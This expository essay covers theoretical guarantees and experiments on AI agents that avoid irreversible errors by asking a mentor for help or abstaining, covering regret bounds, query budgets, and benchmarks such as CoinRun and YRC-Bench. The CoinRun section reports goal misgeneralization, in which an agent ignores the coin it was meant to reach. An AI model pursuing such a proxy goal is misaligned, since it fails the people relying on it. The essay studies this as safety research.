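Suppose an agent drives a rover for 1,000 rounds among three states: a ridge, a plateau and a valley. The rover starts on the ridge. The mentor's route earns 0.50 in the first round and always leads to the plateau, where every round earns 1. The agent takes a slightly different route, which earns 0.49 and has a 1% chance of ending in the valley. Rounds in the valley earn nothing, and the rover can never leave it. After the first round, the agent always does what the mentor would do in the same state.

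| Expected reward | Mentor, in the mentor's states | Mentor's actions, in the agent's states | Agent, in the agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Rounds 2 to 1,000 | 999.00 | 989.01 | 989.01 |
| Total | 999.50 | 989.51 | 989.50 |

The regret is 999.50 − 989.50 = 10.00. Comparing the last two columns instead would give a regret of only 0.01, because that comparison puts the mentor in the valley whenever the agent is there. If the agent's route always led to the valley, the difference would still be 0.01, but the true regret would be 999.01.

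Plaut and colleagues use the middle column to split regret into two parts.

- State-based regret is the first column minus the second, here 9.99. It measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, assuming the mentor's actions in both.
- Action-based regret is the second column minus the third, here 0.01. It measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the agent's own states.

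### From catastrophe to reward

The additive regret in the catastrophe model is the total difference between the payoffs of the mentor's actions and the agent's, in the states the agent visits. Suppose an algorithm keeps it below some number R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm, without any changes, then has a reward regret of at most

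(T + 1)·R.

In the rover example, suppose the agent's one mistake can lower any such payoff by at most 0.01. Then R = 0.01 and the bound is 1,001 × 0.01 = 10.01, just above the actual regret.

The proof bounds the action-based part by R and the state-based part by T·R. To bound the action-based part, it treats the reward as a payoff. In the catastrophe model, a payoff was a chance of survival, but the bound holds for any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy local generalization. With rewards as payoffs, additive regret and action-based regret are the same.

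The state-based part takes four steps.

1. In each round, define the gap as the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's probability of being in the set and the agent's. For the rover, the gap is zero in round 1 and 0.01 from then on, since the mentor is certain to be on the plateau and the agent is there with a probability of 99%.
2. The gap can't grow in a round where the agent acts as the mentor would. It grows only if the agent's action makes some set of next states less likely than the mentor's action would from the same state.
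3. Use the probability of landing in that set as the payoff for the round. The growth of the gap is then at most the payoff that the agent loses, so the gap never exceeds R.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's states can lower the expected reward in any round by at most the gap. Over T rounds, this adds up to at most T·R.

The factor T appears because one early error can lower the reward in every later round. This factor is also why subconstant regret is so important in the catastrophe model. R has to shrink as T grows for the reward bound to be sublinear. If R stayed at 0.01, the bound would be about 1% of T.

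### Why one definition of catastrophe is not enough

An agent that avoids one kind of catastrophe may still earn very little. Suppose the rover's designers define catastrophe as a breakdown. A rover that drives into the valley undamaged has no regret by this definition, although it earns nothing for the rest of the run.

The reduction requires low regret for all permitted payoff functions at once. One of these is the probability of reaching the plateau, and by this measure driving into the valley is as bad as a breakdown. The designers don't have to think of this payoff function, because the bound covers it. More generally, an action can affect later rewards only by changing the probabilities of later states, and some payoff function in the family measures each such change.

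The argument also depends on the agent never seeing its payoffs. All the bounds then apply to the same behaviour, so the proof can use the most revealing set of states for each round. If the agent reacted to its payoffs, the bounds could apply to different runs, and the proof couldn't combine them.

The transition function must also satisfy local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a state at distance x, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most Lx. A mentor who drives along the edge of a cliff can violate this condition, because the same steering a few centimetres to one side would send the rover over.

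Rewards need no such condition if the agent makes few mistakes. A mistake lowers the immediate reward by at most 1, so the number of mistakes bounds the action-based regret even when rewards change abruptly. This version of the theorem gives

reward regret ≤ (number of mistakes) + T·R.

For example, it would cover a rover that earns nothing for a delivery one second late, as long as the delay doesn't also have an abrupt effect on the next state.

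### The final bound

The agent is the one from the catastrophe model. In the earlier example with a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, it makes at most about 32 mistakes on average. Each now changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L/1,000, so R is again about 0.032L. With L = 1, the reward regret is then at most

32 + 1,000,000 × 0.0316 ≈ 31,700,

or about 3% of the largest possible reward. Almost all of this is state-based regret. The 32 mistakes themselves hardly matter, but each could start a permanent loss with a probability of up to one in a thousand.

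In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that

- the regret is of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ), and
- the expected number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n).

Here D is the largest distance between two states the agent visits, and the bound uses the average of D^n. The transitions must be smooth if d is the VC dimension. If d is the Littlestone dimension, they can be arbitrary as long as local generalization holds, and the 1/σ terms disappear.

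Smoothness is a strong requirement here because it applies to the environment's own dynamics. With a uniform baseline on a continuous space, an action taken in a given state cannot always lead to the same next state. The result for VC classes therefore covers a rover whose wheels slip a little at random, but not one that always moves exactly where its controls send it.

Both bounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so dividing by T gives the same leading term for the average regret and the share of rounds with a query. The table shows this term without constants or other factors.

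| Dimension n | Leading term at a million rounds | Rounds until it falls to 10% | Rounds until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

The other factors can matter even in one dimension. With VC dimension 1, σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the average regret bound falls below 10% only after about 12 billion rounds, assuming the remaining constant is 1.

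As far as Plaut and colleagues know, they are the first to prove that an agent can earn high reward while needing less and less help in an unknown environment of unlimited size, where errors may be irreparable and the agent can't start again. The result is new largely because it allows infinitely many states. Kosoy's Bayesian agent already had sublinear regret in environments with traps, but only with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Plaut and colleagues' agent relies instead on local generalization and a known policy class.

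### Conditions for the guarantee

The regret bound compares the agent only with its mentor. Suppose the mentor always takes a detour that earns 0.8 per round, although a direct route is just as safe and earns 1. The agent learns to take the detour too. Its regret against the mentor is low, but over a million rounds it earns about 200,000 less than it could. It can't discover the better route because it learns only from demonstrations, not from rewards. By contrast, Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor.

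Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the cover may contain up to (41T)^d policies. For a million rounds and a VC dimension of 10, this is about 10⁷⁶. They point to existing techniques that avoid listing the whole cover, but leave applying them to future work. The agent must also observe the complete state, which rules out many tasks where important facts are hidden.

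A perfect detector of unfamiliar states matters more when errors have lasting effects. In the earlier example, a detector that missed 1% of unfamiliar inputs led to 0.32 fatal errors on average. If these errors trap the agent early, they can reduce the expected reward by about 320,000 over a million rounds.

Restarting with longer and longer horizons, the usual remedy when T is unknown, doesn't preserve the guarantee here either, even though reward regret only has to be sublinear. In an MDP with traps, the first stage leaves some fixed probability of a permanent loss that later caution can't reduce. In the one-dimensional example, if the first stage lasts a million rounds and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, the stages' bounds on catastrophe regret add up to about 0.2L, so the resulting bound on reward regret is linear in T.

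### Starting with recorded demonstrations

To improve the poor rates in high dimensions, Plaut and colleagues propose giving the agent an offline data set of examples collected before it starts to act. Recorded demonstrations could fill much of its record of familiar states. Plaut and colleagues expect this to improve the bounds significantly, but they don't prove it.

The existing query bound gives an estimate of how large such a data set would have to be. In ten dimensions, with a million rounds and D = 1, covering the whole space at the agent's familiarity distance of 0.28 takes on the order of 285,000 examples per action. Halving the distance would halve the bound on the harm from each mistake, but it would require about 290 million examples per action.

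Offline data would therefore help most if the agent's states occupied only a small part of the state space. Medical images, for example, may have thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values never occur in a real scan. If past cases resemble future ones, a moderate number of examples might cover nearly everything the agent will see, and the agent could save its queries for the exceptions.

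The demonstrations would have to come from the mentor or from someone who follows the same policy, because the novelty check assumes that a recorded action is what the mentor would do in that state. If a hospital pooled the decisions of several doctors who disagree, the agent could treat an action as familiar that its own mentor would never take in that state, and the bound on the harm from a mistake would no longer hold.

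### Acting without a mentor

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes dependence on a mentor as perhaps the most important limitation, since the approach fails if nobody is available to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain.

The agent has already learned a policy in training. In each round, it either commits, which means following that policy, or abstains, which always earns 0. Abstaining is safe, but the agent doesn't learn what committing would have earned. The reward for committing has no lower limit, but it must be positive at the origin, which represents the training conditions, and can't change by more than L per unit of distance.

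For example, if committing earns 1 at the origin and L = 0.5, committing can't lose anything within a distance of 2. At a distance of 10, the worst possible loss is 4. The agent can therefore learn from small losses before it risks larger ones. As Plaut explains, the algorithm divides the space into bins and always abstains beyond a certain radius of the origin. Within that radius, it commits in each bin until it has enough evidence that committing there loses on average. The radius grows with the horizon, so a longer run allows more exploration.

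The agent's regret is sublinear relative to choosing the better of the two actions in every round, which is a higher standard than matching a mentor. But the result applies to a simpler environment. Liaw and Plaut's formal model draws each input independently from the same distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect what it faces later. An error can be extremely harmful, but it can't trap the agent in a worse situation. The model also requires a fallback that is safe in every round, and some tasks have none. For example, a surgical robot may not be able to stop safely halfway through an operation.

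## How the safety guarantee weakens as the budget shrinks

In the published safety results, the number of queries depends on the number of rounds, but in practice it is more likely to depend on how many hours a doctor or an engineer can spare. The general theorem in Plaut and colleagues' JMLR paper leaves the number of random queries and the familiarity distance r open, so it also gives a safety bound for any given budget. The calculation below applies their theorem but isn't a published result. It starts from an upper bound, so it gives a level of risk that the agent can stay below, and another algorithm might do better.

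### Splitting the budget

Let B be the total number of queries the agent may make on average, and let k be the number of these that are random. Suppose the policy class has Littlestone dimension d and no two inputs are more than 1 apart.

1. The agent spends half of its budget on random queries, so k = B/2. The online learner then makes at most dT/k = 2dT/B mistakes on average.
2. It spends the other half on novelty queries. Covering the input region takes on the order of 1/r^n of these, so the agent can afford a distance r of order 1/B^(1/n).
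3. Each mistake lowers the payoff by at most rL. Multiplying this by the number of mistakes gives an additive regret of order

L·d·T / B^(1+1/n).

The theorem's query count also includes novelty queries that the agent makes because the online learner proposed a wrong action. There are no more of these queries than mistakes, so they fit within the budget, up to a constant factor, if B is at least of order √(dT). When L = 1, any budget large enough to bring the regret bound below 1 meets this condition. Against a smooth adversary, d log B + 1/σ replaces d, where d is now the VC dimension.

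The bound goes to zero as T grows only if B grows faster than T^(n/(n+1)), which is T^(2/3) for two-dimensional inputs. The numbers below are for n = 2 and T = 1,000,000, with d, L and all constant factors equal to 1.

| Budget B | Mistakes, T/B | Distance r, 1/√B | Bound on additive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 333 | 0.018 | 6.1 |

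With 100,000 queries, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 3 percentage points below the mentor's. The bound on this gap rises to 1 with 10,000 queries and 6.1 with 3,000, and both values are uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The reward guarantee becomes uninformative at the same point, because the bound on reward regret is about T times as large and the agent can't lose more than T.

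The budget also limits how long the agent can operate. With 100,000 queries, the bound reaches 1 after about 32 million rounds. Doubling the number of rounds without raising the bound takes about 1.6 times as many queries. Lowering the bound to 1% for a million rounds takes about 215,000 queries, and lowering it to 0.1% takes a million, so the agent would have to query the expert in every round.

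The constants weaken the guarantee further. For two actions and two-dimensional inputs, the proof allows up to 6/r² novelty queries to cover the region. With an even split, the bound is about 0.22 for 100,000 queries and reaches 1 when the budget falls to about 36,000, instead of 10,000. Against a smooth adversary with σ = 0.1 and a VC dimension of 1, the bound reaches 1 at about 77,000 queries, even if all other constants are 1.

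### Comparison with the published settings

The published settings don't always make the best use of the budget. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the agent made about 31,600 random queries but needed only about 2,000 novelty queries to cover the region, and its regret bound was 0.032L. Splitting the same total evenly gives 16,800 queries of each kind. The number of mistakes rises from 32 to 60, but r falls from 1/1,000 to 1/8,400, so the bound drops to 0.007L.

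In general, the JMLR paper's T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries would allow regret of order T^(−1/(2n)), whereas the published bound is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The two rates are almost the same in high dimensions.

The theorem in the ICML paper by Plaut and colleagues is less flexible, because a single parameter sets both the number of random queries and the familiarity distance. With a budget of B queries over T rounds in n dimensions, its regret bound is of order T^(2+1/n) / B^(2+2/n), which goes to zero only if B grows faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For two dimensions and a million rounds, the bound has already risen to 1 when the budget falls to 100,000 queries.

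### What halving the budget does

Halving the budget doubles the number of mistakes and makes each one up to 2^(1/n) times as harmful, so the safety bound grows by a factor of 2^(1+1/n). The next table compares this with label-efficient prediction, again for a million rounds with constants set to 1. The last column gives the budget at which the bound reaches its largest meaningful value, which is T for ordinary regret and 1 for safety.

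| Guarantee | Bound | Factor when B halves | Uninformative at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret, no perfect expert | T/√B | 1.41 | 1 query |
| Ordinary regret, perfect expert | T/B | 2 | 1 query |
| Safety, n = 1 | T/B² | 4 | 1,000 queries |
| Safety, n = 2 | T/B^1.5 | 2.83 | 10,000 queries |
| Safety, n = 5 | T/B^1.2 | 2.30 | 100,000 queries |
| Safety, n = 10 | T/B^1.1 | 2.14 | 285,000 queries |

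Halving the budget matters less in high dimensions because the familiarity distance r hardly depends on the budget there. In ten dimensions, halving the number of novelty queries increases r by only 7%. But r starts so large that the agent needs far more queries before it has any guarantee.

The last column matters more than the factors. Suppose an agent with two-dimensional inputs starts with 100,000 queries and we halve its budget four times, to 6,250. The safety bound rises from 0.03 to 0.09, 0.25, 0.72 and 2.0, at which point no guarantee remains. The same cuts raise the label-efficient bound for a thousand experts from 1.2% to 4.7% excess errors per round, which may still be acceptable.

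### Which queries to cut first

If a fraction f of the budget goes to random queries, the bound in n dimensions is proportional to 1/(f·(1 − f)^(1/n)), which is smallest at f = n/(n + 1). The best fraction is one-half in one dimension, two-thirds in two, and ten-elevenths in ten. Compared with an even split, using the best fraction lowers the bound by 8% in two dimensions and by 35% in ten.

A planned cut to the random queries usually weakens the guarantee more than a planned cut to the novelty queries. Halving the random queries always doubles the bound, because the online learner makes twice as many mistakes. Halving the novelty queries doubles the bound only in one dimension. It raises the bound by 41% in two dimensions and by 7% in ten. The agent still needs some of each, because neither the online learner nor the novelty check is safe by itself.

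Unplanned losses are more dangerous for novelty queries than for random ones. An agent with 50,000 random queries that loses one can expect at most 0.0004 additional mistakes. If it misses one novelty query, it may act on an input unlike any the mentor has answered, and there is no limit on the harm this could cause. An agent can therefore plan for a larger r, but once it has chosen r, it can't safely skip a query that the rule requires.

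### When the budget is a hard cap

The theorem bounds the expected number of queries, so a single run may need more. With an average of 50,000 random queries in a million rounds, the standard deviation is about 220, so a small reserve is enough to cover the variation. The number of novelty queries needed to cover the planned region has a fixed limit, as long as the inputs stay within that region. But the theorem bounds only the average number of novelty queries caused by wrong proposals, and a few runs could have many more.

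Novelty queries also tend to come early. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of input. Inputs of the same kind are within r of each other and have the same correct action, while inputs of different kinds are more than r apart. If the online learner always proposes the right action, the agent makes a novelty query only when it first encounters a kind. After 5,000 rounds it has encountered about 99.3% of the kinds, so in a run of a million rounds, almost all of its novelty queries fall in the first 0.5%. The random queries are spread evenly over the run.

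This is a problem if the inputs change later. Suppose a hospital gives its agent 100,000 queries, half of them for novel inputs, and the agent uses all 50,000 of these to cover the existing range of scans. After 900,000 rounds, the hospital replaces its scanner. The agent has about 5,000 queries left, all reserved for random checks. If the new scans double the diameter of a two-dimensional input region, covering the additional area could take another 150,000 queries.

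An agent without a cap would ask more often for a while, but a capped agent soon has to act on unfamiliar scans without help. It could stop its random checks to save the last 5,000 queries for the new scans, but the online learner would then stop improving just when it has the most to learn. A hospital could reserve some queries for such a change, but how many it needs depends on how different the new inputs will be.

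If the agent needs at most g queries on average, capping it at √(gT) preserves the guarantee only in the limit as T grows. For g = 100,000 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the cap is about 316,000 queries, and the agent may reach it with probability up to 0.32, about ten times the risk of 0.03 in the first table.

### Could another algorithm use fewer queries?

Some policy classes need far fewer queries. With 1,000 candidate policies, a learner that asks whenever the remaining candidates disagree makes at most 999 queries and has zero regret over any number of rounds. The general bound for 999 queries in two dimensions is about 32, so an uninformative bound doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

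Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't show how many queries a class of fixed dimension requires, because the VC dimension of the class in its proof grows with T. A brief search turned up no published lower bound on the mentor queries needed to avoid catastrophe with a policy class of fixed finite dimension. Lower bounds exist for related problems, but they concern ordinary errors.

- *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) considers classes of VC dimension d where the best classifier is wrong with probability η. To come within ε of that error rate, a learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels, provided that ε is at most η/2. With d = 10, η = 10% and ε = 1%, this is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants. For an online learner with the usual error bound, it amounts to about ηT labels over T rounds. The result requires η to be positive, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose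 class contains the mentor's exact policy.
- *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* shows that the number of queries must depend on the eluder dimension if the learner is to achieve the paper's regret bound, even when there are no close calls. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which earlier answers never determine the next. For policies that answer 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, it is nearly the number of possible inputs, although the Littlestone dimension is 1.

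The same kind of policy suggests that the rate T/B^(1+1/n) may be the best possible for classes of a given dimension. Suppose that a million inputs fall uniformly on a unit square, which is divided into 20,000 small squares, and that the agent may make 10,000 queries. The mentor takes an unusual action in one small square, picked at random, and the usual action everywhere else. The class of such policies has Littlestone dimension 1.

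- Each query reveals only whether its own small square is the special one. The agent can ask in at most half of them, so it misses the special square with a probability of at least 50%.
- About 50 inputs fall in the special square. There, local generalization allows the usual action to be perfectly safe at the edge and to become riskier towards the middle, by L per unit of distance.
- Inputs in the square are on average 0.0012 from its edge, so the risks add up to about 0.06L. Allowing for the 50% chance that the agent finds the special square, its expected regret is about 0.03L.

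If the agent tried the unusual action in squares where it hasn't asked, it would almost always be wrong, and the payoffs can make that error much more harmful. In n dimensions, the same calculation gives about T/(2B) inputs in the special region, each with a risk proportional to L/B^(1/n). The regret is therefore again of order LT/B^(1+1/n).

This argument is a sketch, not a proof. With 10,000 queries and L = 1, it suggests a worst-case risk of about 0.03, while the upper bound, with its constants included, is far above that at about 7. An agent with this budget might be quite safe, but the published theorems can't prove it.

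### A budget of zero

As B approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so an agent without a mentor needs another safeguard. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it commits to its existing policy instead, it observes a noisy reward of at most 1. The average reward is positive at the origin but can fall by up to L per unit of distance.

Two impossibility results show how cautious such an agent has to be. The first concerns agents that explore too freely. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance from the origin, and the inputs come from a distribution so spread out that their average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, then has infinite expected regret from that round alone, even though it would learn from the outcome.

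In the second result, every input is at distance T from the origin. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in the other it earns 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the bad world, while an agent that never commits misses 1,000 in the good one. The agent has no safer inputs to learn from, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

### Learning from small losses

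Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids the first problem by setting a limit on how far from the origin it will experiment.

1. It divides the input space into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps the cubes that touch a ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. If an input falls outside these cubes, it abstains.
3. If an input falls inside, it computes the highest average reward that is plausible for that cube, given the rewards it has seen there, and adds an allowance for variation within the cube. It abstains if the result is negative.
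4. Otherwise it commits and uses the observed reward to update the cube's average.

For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8, so a single commit can lose at most about 14L, apart from noise. This loss is large compared with the maximum gain of 1 but small compared with what the agent can earn over the whole run.

The agent identifies the most harmful cubes fastest. One example has one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds, L = 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the observed averages are close to the true ones, the agent needs almost 14,000 commits to rule out a cube where committing loses 0.1 on average, for a total loss of about 1,400. If committing loses 1 on average, it needs about 115 commits and loses about 115 in total. If committing loses 10, it needs only two commits and loses about 20.

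Let v be a bound on the variance of the noise. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is of order

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance from the origin ≥ ln T).

The first term covers mistakes inside the ball, and the second covers rewards the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, because the ball grows and eventually contains almost all inputs. The impossibility result for distant inputs is consistent with this, since it uses a distribution that moves further away as T grows.

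The bound is useful only for very long runs, because an agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. For one-dimensional inputs, with L + v = 1 and a constant factor of 1, the bound's first term alone is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, and it falls below T only after about 24 million rounds. For two-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the agent has about 600,000 cubes to learn about.

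The second term depends on how often extreme inputs occur. It is negligible for a normal distribution with a small variance. For the standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, about 4.6% of inputs lie beyond a radius of 13.8. In a million rounds, the agent would abstain on about 46,000 such inputs, even if committing were perfectly safe.

### Simulations and remaining risks

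Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. They compared it with always committing, always abstaining and a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance. The inputs followed either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or the Cauchy distribution.

When committing always earned 1, both the cautious and standard algorithms did well. When it earned 1 minus the distance from the origin, the standard algorithm still did well on normally distributed inputs but had very high regret on Cauchy inputs. The cautious algorithm kept its regret low in all four settings. Always abstaining avoided large losses, but with Cauchy inputs and the distance-based reward it missed an average reward of about 0.28 per round because it never learned to commit near the origin. These simulations illustrate the theory but don't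 test it in a realistic environment, since the artificial inputs and rewards meet all of its assumptions.

In a real application, the designers would have to know L and the amount of noise, because the algorithm uses both to decide when a cube is harmful. If they underestimate L, committing may be much more harmful near the edge of the ball than they expect. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need to know L.

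The guarantee is also weaker than subconstant regret. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, an agent can make up for any error if the run is long enough. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but not a run of a million. The algorithm relies on this when it accepts losses of up to 14L to find out where committing is worthwhile. For harms that no later success can offset, such as a patient's death, the algorithm would need a limit on total harm, which the regret bound doesn't provide.

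## Experiments with agents that ask for help

Liaw and Plaut designed their simulations to meet their theorem's assumptions. Agents trained on images, robot states or web pages are a harder test, especially of the assumption that an agent can measure exactly how far an input is from those its mentor has answered. Researchers have tried having such agents ask for help when they are unsure of their action, when the input looks unfamiliar, or at random, and have found it hard to do better than random asking.

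### A coin in the wrong place

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, ran an early test with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tended to ignore it and continue to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

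A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. An agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Trinh and colleagues compared three kinds of rule for when to ask. They ran each rule on 1,000 levels and plotted average reward against the share of steps with help, from none to all.

- Five confidence rules asked when, for example, the agent's most likely action had a probability below some threshold.
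- Two novelty rules used Deep SVDD, a neural network that places familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One rule used the screen image, and the other used the agent's internal representation of it.
- The random rule asked with a fixed probability in every step.

Agents using any of the confidence rules did better than the agent without help, even when they asked very rarely, with no significant difference between the rules. With the same share of help, the novelty rule based on images did only slightly better than the confidence rules, while the one based on the internal representation did clearly better. Asking at random did significantly better than the confidence rules and about as well as the novelty rules.

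Under the confidence rules, the agent asked for help too late. It rarely asked near the coin and most often asked at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's confidence in training. When confidence fell below the threshold in 20% of training steps, the agent asked for help in about 20% of test steps, so it was about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as in the right one.

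To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Both scored far above all the other rules and above the mentor playing alone. The policy given the screen image called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation called more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), because it had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often is in the test levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the internal representation doesn't include the coin at all.

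In terms of the safety theorems, the agent was measuring the wrong distance. Two screens that differ only in the position of the coin are almost identical as images, because the coin covers few pixels. If the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, the distance between the two screens in that representation is zero. The correct actions can still differ, so local generalization fails however large L is. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. The agent needs a representation that includes everything the mentor's decision depends on.

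The strong result for random asking also depends on the task. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random queries did well because they often came early in a level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. An agent that asks at random in 10% of steps has an 88% chance of getting help at least once in 20 steps, but only a 10% chance of getting it at a given step that could be fatal. CoinRun also starts a new level after each failure, so average reward measures how often the agent succeeds, not its chance of never failing.

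### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 video games, 3 grid navigation tasks and 5 tasks for a robot arm. In each, a novice that has mastered the training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, and at each step it either acts or yields control to a simulated expert. The novice does not interact with the expert during training. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is named after the choice to "yield and request control".

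Each query subtracts a fraction c of the expert's average reward per step from the novice's score. A novice that always yields control keeps about half of the expert's score when c = 0.5 and nothing when c = 1. Danesh and colleagues average each rule's performance over a range of values of c. This favors rules that work at many values, but it doesn't show how performance changes with the number of queries.

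Choosing a threshold is difficult because the novice can't practice with the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test on the tasks they have, using a less trained copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions instead improved the results very little in most environments. However, the benchmark leaves out environments where this simulation couldn't be made to resemble the test.

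Across 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies, no method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the probability chosen by the same simulation, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. In five environments, the best method was one that needed no tuning, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a fair coin to decide.

Confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun test. This is weak evidence against novelty rules in general, because Danesh and colleagues used only one detector, with its default settings.

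All these rules compare one score with one threshold, which seems to be their main limitation. A neural network that learned when to ask by training with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, such networks did better when their input included direct observations of the environment than when it included only the novice's internal representation or action probabilities, which suggests that the missing coin was not an isolated case.

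### Asking when the nearest labeled state is far away

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) tests a rule much closer to the novelty query in Plaut and colleagues' theorems. Its learner, CRSAIL, controls simulated robots. It starts by imitating recorded demonstrations and then repeats four steps.

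1. It completes an episode on its own.
2. For each state it visited, it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labeled.
3. If this distance is more than R, it asks the expert for the correct action in that state.
4. It adds the answers to its data and retrains.

Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, CRSAIL ignores which action the learner proposes. The answers also arrive after the episode, so they can't prevent an error in it. The experiment therefore tests whether distance identifies useful questions but not whether it keeps an agent safe.

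The learner sets R by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives thresholds from ranked scores. It visits some states before training and chooses R so that a target share of them count as unfamiliar. If later states were statistically interchangeable with these, it would query at most about that share. Firouzkouhi and colleagues note that this condition fails because the learner changes and successive states depend on each other. In their main experiments, the target share is 93% or 95%, so the learner queries the expert in nearly every state at first. The query rate falls as the learner's data cover more of the region it visits.

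The experiments compare CRSAIL with two rules that use several copies of the learner and ask the expert when the copies disagree about the action. One of these rules, ThriftyDAgger, also estimates the risk of failure. The table gives the average number of queries as a percentage of those made by DAgger, which asks about every state.

| Task | Dimension n | EnsembleDAgger (disagreement) | ThriftyDAgger (disagreement and risk) | CRSAIL (distance) |
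|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 9 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 23 | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 11 | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

CRSAIL matched the expert in 74 of 75 runs, compared with 72 for EnsembleDAgger and 61 for ThriftyDAgger. It needed a third more queries than ThriftyDAgger on the hopping task. Firouzkouhi and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which usually falls after a few hops, so being close to its states is a weak sign that the learner is doing well. They did not test asking at random, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from measuring distance and how much from asking less often.

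Firouzkouhi and colleagues also varied the target share on the pushing task. The next table shows the results for each setting, averaged over 25 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Target share | Average number of queries | Runs that matched the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 | 16 of 25 |
| 60% | 201 | 14 of 25 |
| 70% | 309 | 24 of 25 |
| 80% | 313 | 19 of 25 |
| 90% | 456 | 24 of 25 |
| 93% | 565 | 25 of 25 |
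| 99% | 1,223 | 25 of 25 |

Many runs with fewer than about 200 queries never matched the expert, and using more than about 565 brought no further improvement by this measure. The results are noisy, with 24 successful runs in one case and 19 in another at almost the same number of queries.

The pushing task has 23 dimensions. With that many dimensions and 2,000 rounds, the leading term in Plaut and colleagues' JMLR query bound is about 85% of the rounds. CRSAIL asked for help in 28%. This may be because the robot visits only a small part of the space, which would also make the theoretical bounds too pessimistic for such tasks. But CRSAIL chooses R to control the number of queries, not to limit the harm from an error, so it offers no safety guarantee.

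These queries are in addition to the recorded demonstrations, which contain between 1,000 and 20,000 labeled states. On the pendulum task, the average number of queries rose from 254 with 1,000 recorded states to 784 with 10,000, although Plaut and colleagues expect such data to reduce the need for queries. The way CRSAIL sets R may explain the increase. More data bring the nearest labeled states closer, so R shrinks and the standard for familiarity becomes stricter. An experiment with a fixed R would better test whether recorded data reduce the need for queries.

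A learner matches the expert here if it earns at least 95% of the expert's average reward over 100 test episodes. The pendulum expert succeeds in only 90% of episodes, so even a learner that copied it perfectly would drop the pendulum about once in ten attempts, though it can start again in the simulator.

### When the teacher may fail too

*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model that carries out tasks on web pages, such as filling in forms and searching. When this student model fails, it can ask a teacher, the stronger model GPT-4o, to attempt the same task. If the teacher succeeds, the student learns from the difference between the two attempts. Only the student's first attempt at each task is scored, so a query can improve its results on later tasks but not on the current one.

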